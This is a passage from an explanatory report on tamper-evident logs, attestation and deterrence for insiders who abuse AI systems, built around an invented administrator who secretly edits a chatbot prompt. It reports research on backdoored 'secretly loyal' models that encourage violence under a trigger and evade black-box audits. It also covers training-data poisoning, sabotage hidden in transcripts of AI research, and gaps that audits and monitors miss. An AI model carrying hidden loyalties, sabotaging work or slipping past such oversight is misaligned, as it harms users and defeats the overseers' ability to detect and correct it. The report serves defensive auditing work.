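| Somebody keeps a copy of the entries | The loss is evident, but the contents are gone |

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for working out which agent or person caused an accident, explicitly assumes that nobody steals a key, so whoever holds a key wrote whatever it signed. If an insider signs a malicious command with a valid key, the record is still accurate because it names the insider as the author.

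A failed check also doesn't show what damaged the log. The cosmic ray that disqualified a certificate log produced the kind of inconsistency that a forger would, so a company that finds a broken chain must still find out whether Ruth, a faulty disk or a software bug caused it. Nor does a successful check show that the entries were accurate when they were written. If Ruth controls the program that writes them, she can make it describe her edit as a spelling correction, and every later check will pass, because nobody has changed the description.

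## What does a tamper-evident record leave unproven?

A valid consistency proof can show an outside auditor that no old entry in the log of Ruth's prompt edits has changed. The auditor still can't tell whether Ruth made other edits that Sunday, or whether she made the one in the log.

### Acts that never reached the log

If the software never logs an act, the hash chain links the entries before and after it as usual, and every check passes. An old way of changing the prompt that nobody connected to the log would leave this kind of gap.

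Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no amount of sealing can show that a log is complete. Suppose an AI agent's log for a month lists two approved emails. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval that the log omitted. An auditor who reads only this log has to give the same verdict in both cases. "Every email had approval" would be wrong in one case and "some email lacked approval" would be wrong in the other, so the only sound verdict is that the log can't settle the question. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the log's fingerprint don't help, because they would be the same in both cases.

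It is much easier for a company to use its log to show that an administrator broke a rule than to show that nobody did. For example, one authenticated email without approval is enough to refute the claim that every email was approved, provided that the record of approvals is complete. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any exception.

Zhao's remedy is to keep a second record of the same acts, outside the control of the people under scrutiny. In an invented example, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which handles every external email, lists four, so the signed log is missing one.

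*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that when an AI agent calls a service, such as a payment system, the service should record the call. The service signs a receipt of what it observed, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and sends it to a public transparency log. Whoever runs the agent lacks the service's key and so cannot forge or alter a receipt. Creating one takes the service about 0.45 milliseconds of computing. A company could apply the same idea to its administrators by having the storage system that holds the model weights, rather than the administrator's laptop, sign the record of each copy.

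The guarantee covers each receipt but not the full set. If a log holds twenty receipts and its operator returns ten, all ten pass. Figuera names three ways to approach completeness:

- The log can sign a statement that its answer to a query leaves nothing out.
- The owner can download the whole log and search it.
- Services can send every receipt to several independent logs, so that one dishonest operator can't hide it.

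The first version of the protocol guarantees none of these, and none of them would reveal an act that involved no participating service. Figuera suggests that designated services could send receipts at regular intervals, so that a missing receipt would be a warning, but has not built this. Figuera also concedes that no service had adopted the protocol in 2026 and that none had a reason to. That obstacle is smaller inside a company, which can order its own systems to issue receipts.

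A company can also measure how much its log misses. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, divides the number of expected events that appear in the record by the number expected. If the approval system passed 20 prompt changes in a week and the log holds 19 of them, coverage is 95%. The count of 20 must come from a source other than the log, or the missing change would drop out of both numbers and coverage would be 100%. An abusive edit is not among the expected events, so this ratio mainly catches missing records of approved changes. To catch the abuse, the company has to check the prompts that the chatbot actually used against the log.

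Some influence leaves no trace in any system. Du and Chen's accident-auditing system, Audita, relies on the assumption that the agents and people involved influence each other only through the recorded channel. In a simulation, Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside that channel. The audit then missed responsibility of 0.157, on a scale where a sole cause scores 1, but it didn't assign anyone too much blame in any of 1,200 trials. That would be less reassuring to an engineer whose manager asked for the edit in the corridor, because the audit would miss the manager's part.

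### The wait for a seal

Audita collects messages for a fixed period, called an epoch, and then seals them by publishing a fingerprint that covers them all. In their proofs about deletion, Du and Chen explicitly assume that the epoch was sealed before the attack. They treat deletion from an unsealed epoch as a compromise of the live recorder, which their theorem does not cover. They say that the length of the epoch and the use of several recorders limit such deletions in practice.

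Shorter epochs cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation that each blockchain anchor needs and projected its price from assumed fees. For a log that records one event a second all year, their prices imply roughly these costs on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and on a cheaper network built on top of it:

| Longest wait for an anchor | Anchors a year | Cheaper network | Ethereum itself |
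| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 3.2 million | $7,200 | $22 million |
| 100 seconds | 315,000 | $720 | $2.2 million |
| 17 minutes | 32,000 | $72 | $220,000 |

Immediate anchoring costs money. Brömme notes that it also exposes more metadata, such as the hours when a company's staff are busy, while batching hides this but weakens the evidence of when something happened.

A company needn't treat every entry alike. If Ruth's team makes 20 prompt changes a week, anchoring each one separately on the cheaper network would cost about $2.40 a year. If the chatbot already refuses unlogged prompts, the company could also require a witness's signature before a new prompt loads, which would eliminate the interval for prompts. But then nobody could repair a faulty prompt while the witness was offline, so the company would need an emergency route, and prompts loaded that way would still have the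 interval.

Anchors can also arrive late. When the blockchain is unavailable, Bindschaedler and colleagues' system lets the agent keep running, and the unprotected period grows until the connection returns. An operator could cause the same delay on purpose, so an outside party has to check that anchors arrive on time.

### Entries that were false from the start

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a seal exposes false entries. They used aider, a program that lets an AI model work on code and records what happens. They sealed aider's record with a hash chain and made the program record events falsely. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

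Such errors also occur by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used program of the same kind, left some of the model's actions out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. For example, when the model requested several actions in one reply, the program refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. The records looked orderly, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a second ledger outside the program.

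Mechanically comparing a record with an outside ledger detects tampering far more reliably than careful reading does. The researchers altered one item in each of 115 records and gave every copy to three people. By majority, these readers noticed 37% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 10% of the genuine ones. The AI model that caught the most alterations found 85% of them but also suspected 42% of the genuine records. In a separate set of runs, mechanical comparison with the outside ledger caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records, though with so few records the true false alarm rate could be as high as 3.5%.

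In Ruth's case, the log should therefore hold the old and new text of the prompt instead of her description of the change. The machine that runs the chatbot should have a different administrator and should record the fingerprint of the prompt it loaded. If the log shows a corrected spelling and the machine loaded a prompt that recommends an investment firm, the fingerprints won't match. This check fails if the two administrators collude or if one person controls both machines. It also can't test the reason Ruth typed for the edit, because no second system observes her reasons.

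### The key and the person who used it

In Zhao's example, the gateway's record of the fourth email shows only which account sent it. The agent may have sent the email by an unlogged route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao does not decide among these explanations until another record, such as one identifying the program that connected to the gateway, can settle the question.

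Giving everyone their own account removes much of the ambiguity about who did something, unless people lend their credentials, as Linwei Ding lent his badge. If an engineer shares a password so that a colleague can finish an urgent repair, the log accurately records which account was used but points to the wrong person.

A hardware key is a small device that keeps the private key inside it and signs only when someone touches it. A criminal who steals Ruth's password from abroad can't use it to sign, and an investigator can ask who had the device that night instead of who might have known a password. A device that also checks a fingerprint ties the signature more closely to Ruth, but the signature still can't show whether someone forced her to sign or whether she read the text on her screen first. The company must also protect the record of which device belongs to whom, since an account manager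 who registers a new device in Ruth's name could produce signatures that look like hers.

If someone steals a key, the company has to decide which signatures to trust. Figuera's protocol uses the time the transparency log added each receipt, because a thief can write any date inside a receipt but can't change when the log added it. The protocol accepts receipts logged before the company revoked the key and rejects later ones. Suppose a thief takes Ruth's key on Monday and the company revokes it on Thursday. The thief's signatures from those three days will look exactly like hers.

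Even a signature by the right person may be weak evidence of blame. Du and Chen simulated 600 incidents in which attackers with valid keys manoeuvred an innocent participant into becoming a cause of an accident. Audita reported the participant as involved in all 600 and culpable in none, because it finds participants culpable only if their own signed acts broke a registered duty. A colleague who approves Ruth's edit in good faith would benefit from the same distinction, but only if the company had written down what an approver must check.

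### Destroyed logs

If someone deletes the only copy of a log, a root held outside the company proves only that the log existed.

Audita keeps a little more, since its seals include an identifier for each message that names the author. An auditor can therefore list whose messages are missing, but the author of a missing message may not be the person who destroyed it. Du and Chen prove that deleting sealed messages can't turn established responsibility into a finding of innocence. Suppose two agents each issued a command that would have caused an accident on its own, so each has a responsibility of ½. If someone destroys the second command, Audita reports the first agent's responsibility as between ½ and 1. In 450 simulated deletion tests, the reported range always contained the true value. The method still can't recover the missing command's contents.

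Records are often lost by accident. In another part of Zhao's example, a firm loses an hour of its approval records while moving them to new storage. Zhao rates the affected email as undecidable, because an approval may have existed, and reports the lost log as a separate failing. If the firm treated every gap as proof of guilt, it would punish honest staff for a failed disk, but excusing every gap would let an abuser gain by creating one.

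An outside party, such as an auditor, can protect the entries by keeping a copy. Encryption lets the auditor store them without reading them, but nobody can read them without the decryption key. Under Figuera's protocol, an owner who loses that key can never read any past receipt again. Copying users' conversations also creates more places from which they can leak, so a company might send its auditor full entries about administrators' acts but only fingerprints of the conversations.

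### Records that nobody reads

Cloudflare missed the false certificates for its address partly because it managed so many names that it had "not been possible for us to keep up with manual reviews", according to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. A company could have an AI model read the records, but the models in Dai and colleagues' experiment overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share of their evidence that rested on more than the agent's own words. Brömme adds that an AI auditor's finding is only a claim, which misconfiguration or manipulated input can distort, and recommends that people regularly check samples of its findings against the records.

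Another answer is to show the record to people with a personal reason to read it. *Rethinking People Analytics With Inverse Transparency by Design* (Zieglmeier and Pretschner, 2023) proposes that employees see every use of their data. A chatbot company could do the same for its users, listing who opened a conversation, when, and for what stated reason. A user whose former partner works there would recognize a name that a hired reviewer would not. Students who worked with such a system for three months in a simulated software department all said they would want it at work. This is evidence that people like the idea, but it doesn't show that they catch abuse with it. The company would also have to delay some notices, for instance while it investigates a user for fraud.

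Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the operator of a log deposit money that anyone could claim by proving that the operator had broken the rules. This could reward people for checking the mathematics, but a false entry that was sealed correctly would not give them the proof they need to claim the money.

| Guarantee | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The log contains every act that the second writer recorded | Every relevant act passes the second writer, whom the log's administrator doesn't control | Acts by a route that neither record covers |
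| No sealed entry has changed | The seal came before anyone could interfere | Entries lost or altered while they waited |
| An entry reads as it did when the software wrote it | The software wrote the truth, or an independent record agrees with it | Errors common to both records; the reason for the act |
| A particular key signed the entry | Only its owner could use the key | Lending, coercion, or theft before revocation |
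| An entry is missing | An outside party holds the root, and the list of sealed entries survives | What the entry contained, and who destroyed it |
| Anyone with the proofs can detect tampering | Somebody checks them, and somebody who understands the work reads the entries | Abuse that looks like routine work |

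## What has to be recorded about an AI system?

A company has to decide which acts belong in its log before it can look for gaps. Ordinary server logs hold requests and error messages, and an investigator would learn little from them about Ruth's Sunday edit to the prompt. When administrators are the suspects, the acts below matter most. The last column gives a second record that an investigator could compare with the log entry, if someone other than the suspect keeps that record.

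| Act | What the entry should hold | Record to compare it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing a system prompt or safety filter | Full old and new versions, the reason, who proposed and approved the change, when it took effect and for which users | Fingerprint of the version that each server loaded |
| Opening or copying model weights | The model, the person, the program that read the files, the amount of data and its destination | The storage system's count of data read |
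| Training a model | Fingerprints of the starting weights, data, code, settings and final weights; who added each batch of data | The computing cluster's list of jobs |
| Using a helpful-only model | The person, the project that justifies the use, and the whole conversation | The model server's count of requests |
| Reading users' conversations | Who opened which conversation, when, and for which complaint or investigation | The database's list of queries |
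| Changing permissions or the logging itself | Old and new settings, the person and the approver | A notice to an outside party |

The chatbot's own servers read the weights whenever they start, so an entry that records only "weights read" will appear many times a day. To distinguish a restart from a theft, the entry must also include the program, the amount of data and the destination.

An employee's misuse of a helpful-only model takes place in the conversation itself, so the log entry needs the full text. But when an engineer opens a former partner's conversation, the abuse is the act of opening it. The entry should record that access without the text, since copying the text into the log would let more people read it.

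The outside party has to receive notice of a change to the logging before the change takes effect. Otherwise an administrator could switch off the log and then act. The setting at Anthropic that disabled both the biological-weapons classifiers and the log of their warnings counts as such a change, although its main purpose was something else.

Agent Flight Recorder, the log that Bindschaedler and colleagues built for AI agents, has a structure that would also suit records of what people do. Each entry has separate fields for the action the agent proposed, the rules the software checked, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. Other fields identify the documents the agent had read, the version of its code and whoever delegated the task. If Ruth gets approval to copy one test file and her program copies the whole folder, an investigator can see that the command differed from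 the proposal.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and looked for the safety check that mattered. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the relevant field returned just that one. The researchers wrote the queries themselves and knew what they had planted, so a real investigator would probably do less well.

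### One prompt change, from proposal to deployment

Suppose Ruth wants the chatbot to send users with tax questions to the tax authority's website. The current prompt has fingerprint P1, and her new version has fingerprint P2.

1. Ruth writes the new text and gives a reason. She signs P1 and P2 together with her hardware key.
2. A test program puts a fixed set of questions to the chatbot under the new prompt and signs the results along with P2.
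3. Amir, a colleague, sees the two versions side by side. If he agrees, he signs P1, P2 and the date on which his approval lapses.
4. The log's software adds an entry with both texts, the reason, the test results and the signatures. Outside witnesses sign the log's new root.
5. Each server downloads the new prompt and computes its fingerprint. It loads the prompt only if the fingerprint matches the signatures, the entry is in the log, and the prompt now running has the fingerprint P1.
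6. Each server signs a receipt with P2 and the time, and sends it to a log that Ruth's team does not run.

If Ruth adds a sentence after Amir's approval, the text no longer matches P2 and the servers reject it. Signing P1 as well stops Ruth from bringing back an old prompt without new approval. Last year's prompt, for example, still has valid signatures but may lack a warning about medicines. An engineer who restores an older prompt in an emergency therefore needs a separate route, which the servers must also log.

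Bindschaedler and colleagues also record what the approver saw. If the screen showed Amir only a summary, he may have approved a sentence he never read.

The model usually receives more than the system prompt. Software may add the date, search results, notes about the user, or, for a small share of users, an experimental version of the instructions. An abuser could hide the investment tip in a version that only 1% of users receive, so the record has to include all standing text and the rules that decide which users get each piece.

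However, the servers perform the crucial checks. If Ruth administers them, she can remove the checks and make the servers sign false receipts.

### Does the published prompt actually run?

After the night-time change to Grok, xAI promised to publish the chatbot's prompts on GitHub. However, its servers may load a different prompt from the published one. Users can't check this by asking the chatbot for its instructions, because it may misquote them or follow an order to conceal them.

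Hardware attestation gives outsiders better evidence of what code a system is running. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. When the program starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program's code and initial data, called a measurement, and signs it with the hardware's own key. A user's device can check the signature with the manufacturer's help, compare the measurement with the expected one, and refuse to send data if they differ.

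The method can cover prompts and filters. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a system in which anyone with the evidence file can check that an agency used the approved model, scoring rubric and prompt to assess a grant application. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a similar system that lets a user verify that a particular open-source safety filter ran when an AI agent produced its reply.

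If a company changes its prompt 20 times a week, publishing a new measurement each time would be awkward. The company could instead measure a small program that loads only prompts with proof that they were logged. The measurement would then stay the same, and readers would follow the changes in the prompt log.

But a measurement is only a string of characters. To learn what the program does, somebody has to read its source code, build the program from it, and get exactly the same measurement. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the measurements of 115 deployments of trusted execution environments, not limited to AI. Of these, 88 lacked source code, something to compare the result with, or both. Among the other 27, the researchers reproduced seven measurements from public instructions and three more with private help from the developers.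 They could not reproduce the measurements of the remaining 105 deployments, 91% of the total.

The obstacles were often mundane, such as a build tool that writes the current time into the program, so no two builds are identical. Ten of the 12 developers Wilde and colleagues interviewed said they neither prioritised nor considered reproducibility. For most of these deployments, a user can confirm that the program came from the developer but not what it does.

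Public logs of software builds help fill this gap. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed protocol for evidence about AI decisions, describes two existing tools, in-toto and Sigstore. In-toto gives each step of a build a verifiable signature, and Sigstore combines software signatures with a public log. If an administrator deploys a secret build, its signature will be missing from the log.

Apple combines attestation with a public log in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple promises that users' devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software (quoted in Willison, 2024). The software releases go into an append-only log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log's consistency, download each release and run it on their own Mac. As with browsers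 that reject unlogged certificates, the check on the server happens on the user's device, which Apple's server staff do not administer.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also requires that Apple's engineers have no privileged way around the privacy protections, even during a severe outage, and that nobody can gain more access by loading extra software onto a running server. A company that adopted these rules for its chatbot could not log in to a server to repair it. It would have to publish a corrected release and wait for the servers to load it.

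*Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that Apple extended the system to Google's data centres in June 2026. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware involved. Attestation of any component that could leak users' data relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so stealing one manufacturer's key would not be enough to fake the attestation. Apple planned to introduce all the protections gradually during a summer preview.

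Apple still writes the software. If someone at Apple put a harmful instruction into an official release, the devices would accept the release, though outside researchers could inspect it.

Most AI services do not yet offer users such evidence. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock as of May 2026. None offered attested answers through its API, although Google, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia already sold the underlying technology. Ansari attributes the gap to product decisions and estimates that companies could close it within two or three years.

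### Why a complete training record can miss the harm

If a company records every file, setting and command used to build a model, an auditor can confirm that the model came from those inputs, but may not notice that one of them was harmful.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a foreign state or one of the AI company's own executives. The paper reports that one deployed frontier model systematically consulted a specific individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

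In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Lamerton and Roger deliberately planted such a loyalty in three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model, by training them further on 60,237 invented conversations. In some conversations, the user held extreme views that would benefit a certain politician if acted on, and the model encouraged violence, sabotage or other extreme acts. In the rest, the user lacked such views or the politician was a different one, and the model refused.

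The trained models encouraged extreme action in about 70% of the test conversations that met the condition. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user's views did not fit, and in at most 1% of conversations about another politician. In ordinary conversations, their answers were statistically almost the same as the original models'.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by talking to them, without examining their inner workings. They asked about the loyalty directly, or wrote the opening of the model's answer or of a hidden note in which it planned that answer. They also had the model continue plain text outside the chat format and write both sides of a conversation. The results depended on how much the auditor knew beforehand.

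| What the auditor knew | Detection rate |
| --- | --- |
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, and which situation triggers this one | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and which politician this one favours | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

Each rate comes from 30 answers, so a single zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. But the zeros recurred for every technique and every trained model until the auditors knew the politician's name. Petri, an automated tool that holds long conversations with a model and scores them, also failed to elicit the behaviour without the name. With the name and the trigger, it elicited the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. This result was hard to interpret, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of such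 conversations before any special training.

The training data gave much better evidence. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations into ordinary ones and had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each of 100 random samples from each mixture was, on a scale of 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven samples with the top rating were harmful. When 3.1% was harmful, one of the three top-rated samples was, which is still enough to start an investigation.

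Random sampling would not work if the harmful fraction were much lower. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a sample of 100 would contain none about 99% of the time, so the monitor would have to read everything. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier research showing that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simpler backdoor during a model's initial training. They also warn that a more skilful attacker could write training data that looks harmless to a monitor.

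A company that wants to search its training data later must keep the data itself, not just a fingerprint of it. It should also record who contributed each part, so that an investigator who finds one suspicious conversation can find everything else the same person added.

People also struggle to find sabotage in records of research work. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors tried to tell sabotaged projects from honest ones using reports and logs of file changes and commands. They scored 0.588 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and on average identified the main method of sabotage about a quarter of the time. The logs omitted the researchers' private reasoning and the intermediate versions of some large files, so a fuller record might have helped. But the experiment is some evidence that auditors can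 have most of the relevant facts and still miss the abuse.

### What companies record today

Cloud companies host many AI systems, and their default settings determine what a customer can investigate later. Google's cloud always logs administrative changes, but by default it logs who read which data only for the database BigQuery, according to Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs*. If a customer keeps a model's weights in Google's ordinary storage with the default settings, these logs will show who changed the permissions on the files but not who copied them.

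Investigators of cloud break-ins regularly face this problem. SC Media describes cases where permissions suggest an attacker could have read stored files, but no access log exists to show whether they did. In other cases, the logs expired before anyone suspected an intrusion.

Ansari reports that Google keeps audit logs for 30 to 400 days by default, depending on where the customer stores them, while OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse by customers for 30 days unless the law requires longer. Linwei Ding's first upload went unnoticed for about 19 months. With 400 days of logs, investigators would have had no record of the first six months of his uploads, and with 30 days they would have had no record of any of the year's uploads.

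None of the three largest cloud companies signs or chains its records of individual AI requests, according to *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording AI agents' work. The nearest equivalent is Amazon's CloudTrail, which can produce signed fingerprints of its log files, but these cover calls to Amazon's services, not what a model received and answered. The fingerprints are fairly strong evidence against a customer's own administrator, who does not have Amazon's signing key, but weak evidence in a dispute with Amazon.

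Cost does not explain the gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured Agent Flight Recorder against plain logging on 10,000 simulated events:

| | Plain log | Agent Flight Recorder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical time per entry | 20.3 millionths of a second | 47.6 millionths of a second |
| Storage per entry | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |

At these rates, logging a million acts a day would take about 48 seconds of computing time and half a gigabyte of storage. The slowest 1% of entries took about 30 milliseconds because the software prepares a blockchain anchor after every hundredth entry. The test ran on one computer, but the extra time was also small when the researchers replayed 38 events from real coding agents.

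In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the recorder with all its layers in place caught every edit, deletion and reordering, and every conflicting second version of the log. It still misses actions that bypass it, so they suggest running the gateway that carries out agents' actions in an attested environment, where an outsider could check that nobody had disabled the recording. They have not built this.

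### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rule on logging. Article 12 requires AI systems in its high-risk category, which includes software for screening job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, so a supplier's 30-day log would not be enough.

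*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 12 into a checklist. The checklist covers how detailed the logs are, who may read, search or export them, and which patterns should trigger an alert. It also covers whether the logs identify any outside model the system called and its version, so that an investigator can reconstruct that model's contribution.

Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the article does not require cryptographic tamper-evidence. It also covers events in the system's operation more than the acts of its administrators, and it does not apply to most general chatbots because they are not in the high-risk category. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for uses such as hiring start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay this to December 2027 at the latest, so a company would need to check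 which date applies to it.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties under the Act since August 2025, and the accompanying Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Delaney and colleagues note that the Code's signatories must protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves, and must describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office. The Code doesn't bind other developers, but they still have to show that they comply with the Act.

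California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, have nearly the same text. Large developers must publish a plan that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. SB 53 also covers protecting unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or copying by people inside the company. Delaney and colleagues report that developers must send assessments of internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

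Neither these laws nor the Code requires a tamper-evident log. The two state laws set no minimum standard for the plan, but they require a developer to follow the plan it publishes. A developer whose plan promised tamper-evident logs of access to its weights would therefore be legally required to keep those logs.

### Conversation logs as a target

A full log of users' conversations helps a company find misuse, but it also lets dishonest log managers read those conversations. How much they can read depends heavily on how long the company keeps the log. Anthropic keeps conversations from individual accounts for 30 days, or for five years if the user lets the company use them to improve its models, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A service with a million conversations a day would hold 30 million under the shorter period and about 1.8 billion under the longer one.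 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also keeps unencrypted transcripts on the user's own computer for 30 days by default, and the administrator of an office laptop could read them.

Bindschaedler and colleagues reduce the danger by storing the contents of events outside the log, with each event encrypted under its own key. The log holds only fingerprints and a few details such as the time. If an auditor needs to see three events out of a thousand, the company hands over three keys. The auditor decrypts those events and checks them against the fingerprints, and the other 997 stay encrypted.

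The software derives these keys from a key for each batch, and derives the batch keys from one master secret. Anyone who obtains a batch key, for instance under a court order, can read the whole batch, and anyone with the master secret can read everything. The company has therefore created a new privileged user whose access it must log and restrict.

Fingerprints can also reveal short texts. If a log manager suspects that a user typed a particular name or diagnosis, the manager can compute the fingerprint of each likely message and look for a match. To prevent this, the company can add a long random value to each message before computing the fingerprint, and store that value with the encrypted contents.

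Users may also have a right to have their data deleted, which is hard to reconcile with a log that nobody is supposed to change. The company can destroy the key and leave the fingerprint in place. In Agent Flight Recorder, the company must also deal with the batch key, because it could use that to derive the deleted key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies European data protection law, which may still treat the remaining details as personal data.

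Some services avoid most of the problem by not storing conversations. Anthropic offers business customers the option of having conversations deleted once the model has answered, unless it needs to keep them to comply with the law or deal with misuse. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to keep no data after a request, and requires that even its error logs not weaken users' privacy. If Ruth's investment tip had reached users of such a service, the company could not look up what the chatbot told them. It could still use the prompt log to work out when the tip was in the prompt, and warn everyone who used the chatbot during those hours.

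## Does the prospect of being recorded deter insiders?

A company that keeps full records of its AI system can find out that an administrator added an investment tip to the chatbot's prompt. The records deter the administrator only if she thinks of them beforehand and expects them to have bad consequences for her. Criminologists and economists usually treat such a decision as a comparison of the gain from an offence with the punishment and the chance of receiving it.

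### The insider's calculation

In the simplest version, a person offends if

G > p × q × C

Here G is the gain, p is the chance of detection, q is the chance of punishment after detection, and C is the offender's loss if punished. The right-hand side is the expected loss from offending.

Suppose an investment firm offers Ruth, who administers a company's AI system, $200,000 to make the system promote the firm. Punishment would cost her $2 million in lost salary, legal fees and damaged prospects, but the company punishes only half the people it catches, because the evidence is sometimes weak and it dislikes publicity. (All these figures are invented.) If Ruth can alter the log, the company has a 10% chance of finding out, mostly through users' complaints. Her expected cost is 0.1 × 0.5 × $2 million, or $100,000, so she takes the money. If the company seals the log, so that any change to it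 can be detected, and has a colleague review it, the chance of catching her rises to 40% and her expected cost to $400,000, so she refuses. She would refuse at any chance above 20%.

The company needs both the seal and the review to get this result:

| | Nobody reviews the log | A colleague reviews it every Monday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth can alter the log | 10% chance of detection, expected cost $100,000 | 10%, $100,000 |
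| The log is sealed | 10%, $100,000 | 40%, $400,000 |

If the log is unsealed, Ruth can delete the entry on Sunday night, before the colleague reviews it, and the colleague finds nothing. A colleague who checked every change within minutes might still catch her, so fast review can partly replace the seal. If the company seals the log and nobody reads it, the entry survives, but the company still depends on users' complaints.

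Once a complaint has started an investigation, an unread sealed log makes punishment more likely because the entry is intact. But this barely affects Ruth's decision. With detection still at 10%, raising the chance of punishment after detection from 50% to 90% brings her expected cost to only $180,000. Even if detection always led to punishment, her expected cost would be $200,000, which is no more than the bribe.

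Ruth's calculation depends on her beliefs, which may be wrong. If she thinks nobody looks at the log, she will take the money even though a colleague reviews it. A company that only pretends to review its log may deter her until she sees a colleague get away with something similar. *Deterrence and punishment experience impacts on ISP compliance attitudes* (Aurigemma and Mattson, 2017) reports a survey of 239 US Defense Department employees about the department's restrictions on USB drives. The threat of punishment affected their attitudes differently depending on whether they, or someone they knew of, had already been punished. Aurigemma and Mattson reason that an employee who sees a persistent rule-breaker finally receive only a light punishment will think less of the rules.

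The formula also assumes that people weigh costs and benefits. Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) urge security researchers to examine the basic assumptions of deterrence theory, because they affect where the theory applies.

### Certainty and severity

In the formula, a harsher punishment deters as much as a higher chance of detection. The company could leave detection at 10% and raise the cost of punishment to $8 million, and Ruth's expected cost would again be $400,000. Research on crime suggests that real offenders respond differently. *Deterrence*, a review of that research by the criminologist Nagin, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

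Some of the evidence comes from sudden increases in punishment. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rates were about 20% lower than those of a comparable group, but the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. In Richmond, Virginia, the threat of longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. Offending in Florida did not fall noticeably at age 18, when young people move from juvenile courts to much harsher adult courts.

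Short but near-certain punishments did better. In a randomised trial with people who owed court fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin takes this as a reminder that certainty deters only if the consequence is unpleasant, though it need not be harsh.

Part of the explanation is that an arrested person may lose friends, a job and social standing before any court reaches a verdict. Similarly, if Ruth's employer dismissed her for secretly selling space in a prompt, few AI companies would hire her afterwards, even if no one prosecuted her.

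According to the US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), there is no evidence that deterrence grows when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely. If the same holds for insiders, a company will deter more of them by raising p through frequent review than by raising q through better evidence against the people it has already caught.

Most of this research concerns street crime and police patrols, which are very different from prompt edits. But *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* (Kuo, Talley and Cheng, 2019) cites a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, in which the certainty of punishment also mattered more than its severity for white-collar offences such as fraud and tax violations, which more closely resemble insider abuse.

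### What employees say they would do

Studies of workplace security are less clear. A 2019 meta-analysis pooled 35 of them, with 10,547 observations, and measured how strongly employees' views of punishment correlated with their compliance with security rules. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| | Severity of punishment | Certainty of punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
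| All studies | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Non-malicious acts, such as private web browsing | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Partly or wholly malicious acts, such as unauthorised access | 0.40 | 0.30 |

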